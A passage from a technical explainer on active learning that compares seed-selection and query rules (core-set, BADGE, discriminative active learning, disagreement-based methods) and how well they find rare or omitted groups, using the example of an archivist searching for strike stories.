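Mussmann and colleagues also found that the loop could start from the flawed Quora data and end up about as accurate. The classifier trained on that seed labelled too many pairs as duplicates, so nearly all its early queries were non-duplicates, and their labels gradually corrected the error. A keyword seed tends to make the classifier err the other way and reject members of the class with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling is much less likely to query those members.

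### Choosing varied examples before labelling

A pretrained model can turn each text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the pool into groups, and the annotator labels one or more items from each. The seed set covers many kinds of example without anyone having to name the kinds.

*DEUCE* extends this idea to cover the likely classes as well as the content. It works in four steps:

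1. A language model fills two blanks for each text, one for its meaning and one for its category. The model's internal representations at the blanks give one embedding of the content and another of the probable class.
2. The method compares the second embedding with the names of the classes, which gives a rough prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.
3. It links texts that are close in content or in predicted class, with the strongest links between texts that are close in both.
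4. It builds several candidate seed sets by repeatedly adding the text farthest from those already chosen, and keeps the candidate with the highest total uncertainty. Uncertain texts count for more if their neighbours are uncertain too.

Across six text datasets, classifiers trained on 32 examples chosen this way averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 57.2% for random examples. With 128 examples the gap was smaller, at 81.1% against 76.6%. Choosing the texts with the most uncertain predictions, without regard for variety, was worse than choosing at random at every sample size. With 128 examples, it missed at least one of the 14 classes in a dataset of Wikipedia extracts.

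*DEUCE* attributes its gains largely to better class balance, but balance can't fully explain them. On a set of questions sorted into six types, a rival clustering method, PATRON, picked 15 times as many examples of the most common type as of the rarest, while random sampling picked 8 times as many. PATRON still reached 91.1% accuracy, against 85.6% for random sampling.

These experiments train a classifier only once, on the seed set, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts once the classifier starts choosing its own examples. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, trained a model to find objects in aerial images and continued for four rounds after the seed. A clustered seed of 50 images gave a detection score of 43.8, against 37.2 for a random seed. The clustered seed saved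 labels along the way, but by the last round the scores were 56.9 and 56.4, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) tried seeds chosen by clustering and seeds made of images that were difficult for a self-trained model. They couldn't show conclusively that either beat random seeds in the long run. This negative result is more credible because they had their experimental plan reviewed before running it. But they planned to label 10% of each dataset as the seed, or thousands of images. A random sample that large is very unlikely to miss even a group that makes up 1% of the data, so a cleverer method has little room to improve on it.

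The gains also depend on how well the embedding separates the groups that matter. Portella, Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, compared two ways of clustering images with a first budget of one label per class. The newer method raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 65.9%. It was 12 points better on one dataset of everyday objects and animals but nearly 5 points worse on a dataset of object photographs. After eight rounds, the methods' ranking had reversed on three of the eight datasets, although they also chose different images in the later rounds. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), which selects medical scans, clustering scored 0.912 against 0.909 for random selection in one setting and 0.931 against 0.933 in another.

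### Matching the seed to the class

A random seed is the best choice when the smallest group that matters makes up at least a few percent of the pool. It doesn't require guessing what the groups are, and the annotator can calculate the risk of missing one. Clustering is most useful when the budget is only a few dozen labels and a pretrained model already distinguishes the relevant kinds of example. It offers no comparable guarantee, and most of *DEUCE*'s tests used balanced classes. Attenberg and Provost doubted that clustering would find very rare classes, because the rest of the pool is so varied that it can take up all the clusters.

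When a class makes up well below 1% of the data, searching is often the only practical way to start. Suppose 0.5% of the archivist's stories are about strikes, and finding one by search takes as much effort as labelling two stories. Finding fifty strike stories then takes the effort of 100 labels, whereas random sampling would need about 10,000. The archivist can use some of the effort saved to search with different words, such as "walkout", "picket" and "industrial action", and to label random stories that represent everything else.

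The archivist should apply those search terms only to the seed set and leave the pool and the test data unfiltered. Attenberg and Provost warn that people often use phrase filters to make a rare class more common in both. A filter that requires the word "strike" removes every story that describes a doctors' strike only as a "walkout", so the loop can't find those stories and their absence doesn't affect the test results.

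## Choosing queries for diversity as well as doubt

Even if the archivist searches carefully, the seed set may lack some kinds of strike story, and uncertainty sampling may never find them. Researchers have therefore changed the query rule so that it can also select examples for reasons other than the classifier's doubt about them.

### Reserving some queries for random examples

The simplest change is to choose a fixed share of every batch at random. Suppose the archivist can label 1,000 stories and chooses 100 of them at random. Like a random seed set of that size, those 100 have a 0.6% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the collection and a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. These chances don't depend on the classifier's predictions or on any measure of similarity between stories.

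The method needs many queries to find rare groups. In the hate speech data that Silcock and Löwe used, the groups missing from the seed sets account for 240 of the 31,587 training comments. An annotator who labeled 200 comments at random would find 1.5 from these groups on average and have a 22% chance of finding none. With 1,000 random queries, the annotator would find only about eight.

A few random labels may also fail to change the classifier. In Dasgupta's example of four groups on a line, suppose a share q of the queries is random and the rest fall in the mixed group. The worse threshold then misclassifies 0.05q of the queries, and the better one misclassifies 0.025q + 0.5(1 − q). The better threshold makes fewer mistakes only when q exceeds about 95%, which leaves little active learning in the loop. Giving the random labels more weight can fix this, and so can using a classifier that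 can draw several boundaries.

Another option is to randomise every query. In *Dirichlet Active Learning*, Miller and Murray (2023) suggest picking examples with probability proportional to their score, instead of always taking the top one. If the score were entropy, a story the classifier gives a 2% chance of being about a strike would be about a seventh as likely to be picked as a story at 50%. That gives the doctors' strikes a real chance of being picked, but every weather report gets the same chance. If 99% of the pool is at 2% and the rest at 50%, about 93% of the queries go to stories at 2%, and the rule does little better than random sampling.

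### Covering the pool

Core-set selection ignores the classifier's predictions and spreads the labels out, so that every example in the pool lies close to a labelled one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure closeness by the distance between embeddings taken from the network being trained. The usual algorithm, k-center greedy, builds a batch as follows:

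1. For each unlabelled example, find the distance to the nearest labelled one.
2. Pick the example for which that distance is largest, and treat it as labelled.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then send it to the annotator.

Suppose each story's embedding is a single number. The archivist has labelled a car plant strike at 0 and an ordinary hospital story at 10. The unlabelled stories are three factory strikes at 1, 2 and 4, another ordinary hospital story at 9, two doctors' strikes at 17 and 18, and a garbled page at 30.

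| Pick | Story | Distance to the nearest labelled story |
|---|---|---|
| First | Garbled page at 30 | 20 |
| Second | Doctors' strike at 18 | 8 |
| Third | Factory strike at 4 | 4 |

After core-set selection makes three picks, no story is more than 2 away from a labelled one. The picks include one doctors' strike but not its near-duplicate at 17. Uncertainty sampling, with a threshold halfway between the nearest strike and non-strike, would pick the stories at 4, 9 and 2. It would miss both doctors' strikes because they are far from the threshold, on the non-strike side. But core-set selection used its first label on the garbled page.

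Sener and Savarese justify the method with a bound. Let δ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled one. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss on the whole pool and the average loss on the labelled set differ by at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n),

where λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance, L is the largest possible loss, C is the number of classes and n is the size of the pool. The number of labels doesn't appear. A new label improves the bound only if it shrinks δ.

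The bound assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes on its labelled examples and that neighbouring examples have similar class probabilities. The second assumption is hard to meet in the archivist's case. If the embedding placed doctors' strikes at 10.5, next to the ordinary hospital story, they would count as covered and the rule would select other examples.

The covering radius may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026), in *Diversity-Based Active Learning*, cite a tighter bound that uses the average distance to the nearest labelled example instead of the largest. They also cite tests in which the greedy algorithm, which can leave a radius up to twice the minimum, trained better classifiers than an exact solution, although Sener and Savarese had found their exact method slightly better. Minimising the average distance would suit someone who cares about overall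 accuracy, but it does less for missing groups, because a group with 1% of the pool at a distance of 8 adds only 0.08 to the average.

Outliers call for a similar compromise. Sener and Savarese let their exact method leave 0.01% of the pool uncovered. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes two later rules that favour crowded regions. ProbCover picks the examples that cover as many others as possible, and TypiClust picks typical members of clusters. With a radius of 2, ProbCover would start the archivist's batch with a doctors' strike story, because it covers two uncovered stories while the garbled page covers only itself. If there had been only one doctors' strike story, it too would have covered only itself, and ProbCover would not have favoured it over the garbled page.

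The choice of embedding matters at least as much as the algorithm. Chilamkur and Hochbaum tested k-center greedy with several distance measures, using random forests, which are classifiers that average many decision trees. The best results often came from multiplying the distance between predicted class probabilities by the entropy. This is risky when a group is missing from the labelled examples. If a story about a doctors' strike and a labelled health story are both predicted at 2%, the distance between them is zero. The measure that most helped overall accuracy would therefore bring back the blind spot that core-set selection was supposed to avoid.

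### Spreading out the doubtful examples

Some rules still choose doubtful examples but vary them within each batch. A simple one shortlists the most uncertain examples and picks those farthest apart. This avoids filling a batch with the 40 versions of one news story, but a story about a doctors' strike that the classifier scores at 2% never reaches the shortlist.

BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combines uncertainty and variety without a shortlist. It relies on gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how strongly, and in which direction, training on that example would push the network's weights. Each round has three steps:

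1. Take the network's most likely class for each unlabelled example and pretend that it is the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient for the last layer's weights under that label. This is the example's gradient embedding.
3. Draw the batch with k-means++, an algorithm that picks each new example with probability proportional to the squared distance between its embedding and the nearest one already picked.

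The gradient has one block per class. If z is the vector of features entering the last layer and pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, the block is (pᵢ − 1)z for the most likely class and pᵢz for each of the others. With two classes, the gradient's length is √2·q·‖z‖, where q is the probability of the less likely class. Uncertain examples have long gradients, and similar examples have gradients that point the same way, so the batch tends to contain examples that are uncertain and different from one another.

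The formula also shows why BADGE can miss a group. If two stories have equally long feature vectors, the gradient of a story at 45% is 22.5 times as long as that of a story at 2%. If distances are measured from a gradient near zero, the story at 45% has about 500 times the squared distance, and so about 500 times the chance of selection. Ash and colleagues prove that the pretended label always gives the shortest possible gradient, so BADGE's estimate of how much an example could teach the network is conservative. For a doctors' strike at 2%, the true label would produce a gradient 49 times as long as the one BADGE uses.

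BADGE generally matched or beat its rivals in experiments with three kinds of network, seven datasets and batches of 100 to 10,000. Core-set selection often did well in early rounds but fell behind uncertainty sampling later. On complex data, core-set selection often did worse than random sampling when the network lacked convolutional layers, which are designed for images, probably because the features were poor. All these runs began with 100 randomly chosen labeled examples, so they didn't test whether a method can recover from a seed set that omits a group.

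### Finding what the labelled set lacks

Discriminative active learning, or DAL, trains a second classifier to recognise what is missing from the labelled set. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, build each batch in small portions:

1. Train the second classifier, called the discriminator, to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. Its input is the main classifier's internal representation of each example.
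2. Pick the few unlabelled examples that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
3. Treat them as labelled, train a new discriminator, and pick the next few.
4. Send the batch to the annotator when it is full, and retrain the main classifier.

Retraining the discriminator after each portion keeps the batch varied. Once a portion includes one doctors' strike, the retrained discriminator rates the others as less likely to be unlabelled. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that splitting each batch into 10 to 20 portions worked well. They also stopped training the discriminator at about 98% accuracy, since one that separated the two sets perfectly would give every unlabelled example a high score.

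DAL does not consider whether an example is likely to belong to the class being sought. An archive contains sports results, share prices, obituaries and many other stories unrelated to strikes, and the discriminator can keep selecting kinds of story that the labelled set lacks. Most of the labelled examples can therefore come from a varied majority class. In theory, a perfect discriminator would keep the ratio of labelled to unlabelled examples the same everywhere, which would make the labelled set resemble a random sample. This would remove the sampling bias, but it would also remove the extra examples of the rare class.

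Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz compared the rules on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 20 runs each. With batches of 10 or 100, uncertainty-based rules did best, and core-set selection did about as well as random sampling for the smallest batches. With batches in the thousands, nearly all the rules performed alike and beat random sampling. Sener and Savarese had reported that uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling on similar images, and Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz could not explain the discrepancy. The classes in Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz's datasets were about equally common, and they chose the first batch at random, so their experiments had no hidden group for DAL to find.

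### Scores that rise where labels are scarce

Another approach changes how doubt is measured. Miller and Murray let each label count as a fraction of a label for similar examples, and score each example by the variance of the resulting probability estimate. With two classes and no prior preference between them, the variance is 0.083 for an example with no labelled neighbours. It drops to 0.006 once the neighbours have contributed the equivalent of ten labels from the same class.

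A doctors' strike far from every labelled story would therefore get a high score. Miller and Murray prove that K queries are enough to reach K clusters, under assumptions about how a label's influence spreads within and between clusters. As with core-set selection, the method fails if the similarity measure places doctors' strikes among ordinary hospital stories. The many nearby "not a strike" labels would then make the classification of those strikes look settled.

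Karzand and Nowak (2020), in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes*, fit the smoothest function that agrees with every label. For each candidate, they refit the function with whichever new label keeps it smoother, and measure how much its values change across the pool. The annotator labels the candidate that produces the largest change. A candidate between two examples with opposite labels can score highly, and so can one in the middle of an unexplored cluster, because its label would affect predictions for all its neighbours. The method has to refit the function twice for every candidate, once with each possible label. Fitting every label exactly is also a poor idea if the annotator sometimes makes mistakes.

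### Balancing the classes

Class balancing divides the batch equally between the classes that the model predicts. *Mitigating Sampling Bias and Improving Robustness in Active Learning* (Krishnan, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that fills a batch of M examples with M/K from each of K predicted classes. Within each class, it picks the candidates that are least similar to their closest match among the labelled examples of that class. With two classes and a batch of 100, the archivist would get 50 stories that the classifier predicts are about strikes and 50 that it predicts are not, chosen to differ from the labelled stories in each class.

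Krishnan and colleagues score the result as

1 − H/H_balanced,

where H is the entropy of the class shares in the labelled set and H_balanced is the entropy of equal shares. A set split 90 to 10 scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. On three image datasets their rules lowered this score while keeping accuracy competitive with other methods. They call it sampling bias, but it measures distance from an even split and not from the population, so a perfectly random sample of an uneven population gets a bad score. It also ignores what is inside a class. Fifty strike stories that all concern car plants, together with fifty other stories, score a perfect 0.

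The rule can only balance the batch by predicted class. If the classifier mislabels doctors' strikes as non-strikes, they compete with everything else in the archive for the non-strike half of the batch. If most of its predicted strikes are wrong, the strike half will be mostly non-strikes too.

### Restricting queries to characteristic words

Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to recover missed clusters in the Reuters news by restricting which stories uncertainty sampling could choose from. They ran 50 ordinary rounds and then added these steps to each later round:

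1. Rank the words by a chi-square statistic, which shows how strongly a word's frequency differs between the labelled and unlabelled stories, and keep the top 100.
2. From those, keep the ten words that come closest to appearing in half of the labelled stories.
3. Apply uncertainty sampling only to unlabelled stories that contain at least one of the ten words.

The archivist's list might include "union", "pay" and "workers", which also occur in stories about doctors' strikes. The method relies on a missed cluster sharing some vocabulary with the stories already labelled. It still picks the most uncertain of the matching stories, so a doctors' strike at 2% has a better chance of being picked only because it competes with fewer stories.

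After 200 rounds, recall was on average 5.1% higher in relative terms than with ordinary uncertainty sampling, so a recall of 50% would become about 52.5%. Precision fell by 0.6%, which could be due to chance. The change in recall varied widely across the 43 categories. In the GVIO category, recall rose from 54% to about 69%. Medium-sized categories, with prevalences from 0.04% to 4.3%, gained most, although a few of them lost recall.

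The smallest categories didn't improve. At a prevalence of 0.004%, a pool of 200,000 stories contains about eight relevant ones, and five of them could already be in the seed set, which would leave about three to find. The three largest categories lost a little accuracy. Velipasaoglu and colleagues thought a ten-word filter was unnecessary for these categories and too narrow.

### Recovering groups left out of the seed

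Most of these experiments measured overall classifier performance, but Silcock and Löwe tested whether query rules recover particular groups that the seed set omits. In one task, the target class was hate speech against a religious group, with a prevalence of 1.34%. The seed set had 50 target comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 random comments from outside the class. It contained no hate speech against Jews, Christians or five other groups.

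The other task used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Silcock and Löwe combined world news and sport into the target class and thinned it to 1% of the data. The seed set's target articles were all world news. In both tasks they fine-tuned a new copy of DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, in each round. Ten rounds of 100 queries brought the total to 1,100 labels. They repeated every combination 25 times, using the same seed sets for each rule.

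The study compared random sampling with eight other selection rules. One of them, contrastive active learning, picks examples whose predictions differ most from those of their nearest labelled neighbours. Two others are class-balanced forms of DAL. The first runs DAL separately on the predicted members and predicted non-members of the target class and takes half the batch from each. The second randomly removes examples from the larger group until the two are the same size, then runs DAL once on both together. The table gives average results on the test data, with recall as a proportion.

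| Query rule | AG News: F1 | AG News: recall, omitted group | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: recall, omitted groups | Hate speech: recall, seed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Least confidence | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BALD | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Core-set | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
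| Contrastive | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| DAL | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.16 | **0.55** | 0.53 |
| Class-balanced DAL, first form | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Class-balanced DAL, second form | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

On AG News, every active rule recovered between 86% and 91% of the sports articles, and the differences between them could be due to chance. On hate speech, only DAL and its first class-balanced form recovered more of the omitted groups than random sampling. A classifier can raise its recall by flagging more comments, but DAL and random sampling recognised similar shares of the hate speech against Muslims, 53% and 49%. For the groups that the seed set had left out, DAL's recall was three times that of random sampling.

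The resulting classifier is still poor. Its recall of about 54% over the whole class and its F1 of 0.16 imply that roughly nine in ten of its flags are wrong. DAL also did worse than least confidence on AG News, where it chose only 83 target articles, compared with 219 for least confidence, and had a lower F1.

The comments that each rule chose for labelling help explain the results. In the hate speech data, DAL found 101 target comments, 94 of them from the omitted groups. Least confidence found 69, about 27 of them (39%) from those groups. That is more than three times as many from the omitted groups as 1,000 random queries would find, but the least confidence classifier recognised 2% of those groups' comments in the test data, compared with 17% for the classifier trained on random examples.

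Silcock and Löwe think the classifier confidently rejected the religious groups omitted from the biased seed sets, as in older experiments with simpler models. It did choose comments from those groups less often than their share of the pool would suggest. But this missed cluster effect can't be the whole explanation, because least confidence also ended up with a recall of only 5% with unbiased seed sets, whose target comments came from every religious group. Uncertainty sampling may have failed because it filled the labelled set with borderline comments that taught the classifier to reject nearly everything.

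Silcock and Löwe's definition of the class may have made that worse. A comment counted only if its average hate score exceeded a cut-off and every annotator agreed that it targeted a religion. If one annotator disagreed about the target, a hateful comment counted as a non-member, although it might read much like a member. Borderline queries would contain many members and non-members that read alike. News topics are easier to tell apart, and a few labelled sports articles seem to be enough for the classifier to recognise the rest. On AG News, 50% to 60% of the unlabelled articles it assigned to the target class belonged there, compared with around 10% on hate speech. This difference also explains why class balancing helped find target articles on AG News but not target comments.

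### Why core-set selection did worse than DAL

Core-set selection and DAL both look for examples unlike the labelled ones, without using the predicted probabilities. On hate speech, one recovered 16% of the omitted groups' comments and the other 55%. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments don't explain the difference.

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had noted that core-set selection over-represents sparse regions, while DAL should follow the density of the pool. Core-set could therefore have used many of its queries on strange comments with no close neighbours. But density can't explain DAL's success. DAL found 101 target comments in 1,000 queries, whereas a rule that matched the pool exactly would have found about a dozen, and fewer if it corrected for the 50 already in the seed set.

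The two rules also used different representations. Core-set selection used the average of the network's final representations of all the words in a comment, scaled to a standard length. DAL used the unscaled vector that enters the classifier's last layer, which is closer to the classification decision. Differences between hateful and harmless comments may therefore stand out more in DAL's vector. If so, hate speech against an omitted group could look unlike both halves of the seed set. Running core-set selection on the same vectors would show how much of DAL's advantage comes from the rule and how much from the representation.

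Silcock and Löwe list other limits. The seed's bias mattered in only one of the two datasets, so they can't say which kinds of task need DAL. Real keyword searches seldom confine a seed set to a single group. The hate speech test data contain only 63 comments from the omitted groups, with only one directed at Mormons. The study covers a single language model and a single budget. They also used the test sets to choose the number of training passes, but they tuned it only for random sampling, so the choice shouldn't favour any active rule.

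### Other tests on pretrained models

An experiment with images produced almost the opposite ranking. In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) searched for one class at a time in a set of photographs where the average class makes up 1% of the data. Each search began with one member of the class and five non-members, and ran for 25 rounds of ten queries. They used a linear classifier on fixed embeddings from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. To measure variety, they divided each class into up to 32 clusters and counted how many the search had reached.

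Each search started from a single member of the class, so almost every cluster was missing from the seed set. Uncertainty sampling still reached 90% of the clusters, compared with 11% for random sampling, 10% for DAL and 9% for core-set selection. The embeddings must have placed the members of a class close enough together for one image to lead to the others. Core-set selection and DAL used their queries on the other 99 classes.

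DAL may have done so much worse here because the embeddings were fixed. In Silcock and Löwe's experiment, the language model's representation changed with every round of labels and could come to reflect what makes a comment hateful. DINOv2's embeddings contained no information about which class the user wanted, so any photograph could count as unlike the labelled set. The number of queries may matter too, as Zaher and colleagues used only 250.

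Their own rule first takes the examples that the classifier narrowly accepts, then those it accepts with more confidence. It adds rejected examples only if the batch still has room. The rule raised the share of clusters reached from 90% to 95% but made little difference on a large collection of plant photographs. The archivist would have to use it carefully, because stories the classifier scores at 2% come last. Adding a variety requirement to uncertainty sampling helped slightly with one pretrained model (0.89 to 0.90) and hurt with another (0.90 to 0.84).

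Uncertainty also did better in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which searched for a slice, a subset of the data whose members have something in common. On embeddings from a large language model, three uncertainty rules needed fewer labels than clustering, DAL or a simplified core-set method to reach a given accuracy. However, accuracy can look good even when parts of a class are missing. *ALINC* (2026) found the reverse for data arranged as networks of linked items. TypiClust, core-set selection and BADGE had the highest average win rates against the other rules. The uncertainty rules, entropy and margin, didn't beat random sampling on average, though both clearly did on one of the four datasets.

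Such conflicts are common. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite three surveys that each favour a different uncertainty rule and two that favour rules of other kinds. They suspect that choices such as the dataset, the batch size and the model cause much of the disagreement. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) argues that careful tuning helps uncertainty rules more than diversity rules. If so, published comparisons may overstate how well uncertainty sampling works in practice, since an annotator starting a new project has no spare labels for tuning.

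The archivist can get some guidance by labelling a random handful of the stories that the classifier accepts. If only one in ten is about a strike, matching the success rate in the hate speech task, the classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which stories to label, and DAL is worth trying. A high success rate is less informative, because many of the Reuters classifiers had high precision while missing most of their category. Even an archivist whose classifier is usually right about the stories it accepts therefore has reason to use some queries on stories it rejects.

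## Query rules that provably reach the best classifier

An archivist who queries both accepted and rejected stories still has no assurance that more labels will lead to the best classifier in its class. Disagreement-based methods provide that assurance by requesting an example's label whenever the classifiers that might still be the best disagree about that example. Hierarchical sampling instead divides the pool into clusters and draws examples from them at random.

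### Inferring the labels that nobody disputes

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published the simplest disagreement-based method in 1994, and researchers call it CAL after their initials. It assumes separable data, so some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. Examples arrive one at a time, though an archivist with a pool could shuffle the stories and go through them in order. As Dasgupta presents it, CAL works like this:

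1. Put every classifier in the class into the version space.
2. Take the next unlabelled example.
3. If all the classifiers in the version space give it the same label, record that label without requesting it.
4. Otherwise, request the label and remove every classifier that gets it wrong.
5. Return to step 2.

Storing the version space is usually impossible, since even the thresholds on a line are infinite in number, but CAL only has to check whether the surviving classifiers disagree about the new example. It trains twice on the labels recorded so far, once with the new example marked positive and once with it marked negative. If both attempts produce a classifier that fits all the labels, the surviving classifiers disagree, so CAL requests the new example's label.

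Suppose the examples lie on a line, with the rightmost negative so far at 2 and the leftmost positive at 9. An example at 12 must be positive, so CAL records that label without requesting it. An example at 5 could be either, so CAL requests its label.

Dasgupta calls such methods mellow because they request every label they can't infer instead of looking for the most informative one. They still need few labels when the examples lie on a line. CAL then requests a label only when an example lies closer to the true threshold than every earlier example on its side. With a million examples and the threshold in the middle, it requests about 27 labels on average, compared with 20 for a binary search.

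CAL can fail when the data aren't separable, as in Dasgupta's four groups on a line. Once examples from the outer groups have confined the threshold to the space between them, the outcome depends on the next informative label. A positive from the overlooked group removes all the thresholds to its right, and CAL then finds the better threshold. A negative from the mixed group removes all the thresholds to its left, including the better one, and CAL then infers that the whole overlooked group is negative. The overlooked group is twice as large as the negative half of the mixed group, so CAL settles on the worse threshold about a third of the time.

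### When every classifier makes mistakes

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, adapted CAL to data that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. Their method, DHM, doesn't discard a classifier for a single mistake. It keeps inferred labels separate from requested ones and handles each new example as follows:

1. Train one classifier that labels the example positive and another that labels it negative. Each must agree with all the inferred labels and make as few mistakes as possible on the requested ones.
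2. Compare the two classifiers' error rates on all the examples seen so far, using both inferred and requested labels.
3. If one error rate is higher by more than a cut-off Δ, infer the label given by the better classifier. Do the same if only one of the two classifiers exists.
4. Otherwise, request the label.

The cut-off after n examples is

Δ = β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋),

where e₊ and e₋ are the two error rates and β shrinks roughly like √(d log n / n). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and larger for more flexible classes, which need more evidence before DHM can rule anything out.

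In the four-group example, the first few labels might again come only from the outer groups. Uncertainty sampling would then settle on one threshold near the middle, while DHM keeps all the thresholds in the gap under consideration, including some that label the overlooked group positive. When an example from that group arrives, the two error rates are close, so DHM requests the label. After 2,000 examples it would have about 100 labels from the overlooked group and 50 from the negative half of the mixed group. The better threshold makes about 50 mistakes on these examples and the worse one about 100, so the labelled data favour the better one.

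This protection requires many labels. With the cut-off that Dasgupta and colleagues prescribe and a 5% allowed chance of failure, DHM would request every label for roughly the first 870 examples, whereas a random sample of 750 would nearly always have identified the better threshold. DHM would also keep requesting labels throughout the mixed group until about 62,000 examples had arrived, when the cut-off would drop below the 2.5-point difference between the two thresholds. On this problem, DHM saves labels in the outer groups, where it can infer most of them much sooner.

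### Why wrong inferred labels do no harm

After those 62,000 examples, DHM would infer a positive label for everything in the mixed group, although half of it is negative. These wrong labels don't change which classifier ranks first.

Suppose DHM has inferred 900 labels and requested 100, and 30 of the inferred labels are wrong. Two surviving classifiers agree with all 900 inferred labels, so each makes the same 30 hidden mistakes. If they also make 12 and 20 mistakes on the requested labels, their true error rates on the sample are 4.2% and 5.0%. DHM calculates 1.2% and 2.0%. Both figures are 3 percentage points too low, but the difference between them is correct, and DHM uses only the difference.

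DHM either requests or infers a label for every example, so the training set keeps the same mix of examples as a random sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best classifier agrees with every inferred label and so is never ruled out. They also prove that DHM never needs many more labels than random sampling to reach a given error, even when disagreement is so widespread that DHM saves no labels.

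### How quickly disagreement shrinks

The number of labels these methods need depends on how much of the population remains in dispute as the surviving classifiers get closer to the best one. Let the distance between two classifiers be the share of the population on which they disagree. For the best classifier h\*, let B(h\*, r) be the set of classifiers within distance r of it, and let DIS(B) be the examples on which some members of a set B disagree. The disagreement coefficient, in the form used by *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), is

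θ = sup P[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r, over all r > ε,

where ε is the target error and "sup" means the largest value the ratio approaches.

For thresholds on a line, a classifier is within distance r of the best one if at most a fraction r of the population lies between their thresholds. Such thresholds can fall on either side of the best one, so the region where they might disagree with it holds 2r of the population, and θ is 2. Once all the surviving thresholds are within 1% of the best, only 2% of new examples need labels. For linear classifiers through the origin, with k features and examples spread evenly over a sphere, θ is at most about √k.

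The coefficient can be much larger when the class being sought is rare. Suppose the positives occupy a single interval on the line and make up a share p of the population. A classifier that rejects everything, or accepts only a tiny interval elsewhere, is then within a distance of about p from the best one. At every point on the line, some of these classifiers disagree, so the coefficient is at least about 1/p, or 100 for a class with 1% prevalence. In experiments with intervals by Dasgupta and colleagues, DHM requested every label during an opening phase roughly proportional in length to 1/p, then concentrated on the boundaries. A disagreement-based method would therefore do little to help the archivist find the first strike stories.

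Dasgupta gives the following bounds, where ν is the error rate of the best classifier in the class. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Case | Labels with random sampling | Labels with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separable data | d/ε | θ·d·log(1/ε), using CAL |
| Best classifier errs at rate ν | d/ε + dν/ε² | θ(d·log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²), using DHM |
| Fewest possible in the worst case when the best classifier errs | dν/ε² | dν²/ε² |

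With separable data and a small θ, the saving is exponential, as it was for binary search. It is much smaller when the best classifier makes mistakes and ε is small compared with ν. If ν is 5% and ε is 1%, ν/ε² is 500 and ν²/ε² is 25, which suggests a saving of up to twentyfold before the bound multiplies the 25 by θ. Under the slightly different definition that Dasgupta and colleagues use, θ can be as high as 17 here, enough to cancel nearly all the saving.

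A simple case shows why no query rule can avoid the ν²/ε² term. Suppose one region holds 10% of the population, each label there is positive with a probability of 55%, and the learner must classify the whole region as positive or negative. The wrong choice raises the overall error by one percentage point. Because the labels are so noisy, choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 270 of them from the region, however the learner picks them. An active learner can concentrate its queries there, while random sampling needs about 2,700 labels because only a tenth of them fall in the region.

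For nearly two decades, it was unclear whether the disagreement coefficient θ in DHM's bound was unavoidable or a weakness of the methods. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) settled the question with a new algorithm. The leading term of its label bound, which dominates as ε shrinks, does not contain θ and is always smaller than the corresponding term for random sampling, by a factor proportional to ν. Every class of classifiers therefore benefits from active learning when the best one still errs. The theorem is about very small ε, so it doesn't guarantee a saving for someone who can label only a few hundred examples.

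With separable data, pool-based learning achieves the exponential saving on every possible distribution only if a quantity called the star number is finite. As Wang and Dughmi explain, this is the largest number of points for which some classifier can be altered to change its label on any one of them without changing its labels on the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for straight lines in two dimensions, as the example of points on a convex curve implies. Even when the star number is infinite, the disagreement coefficient can be small for a particular distribution, such as examples spread evenly over a sphere.

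### Caution and computation

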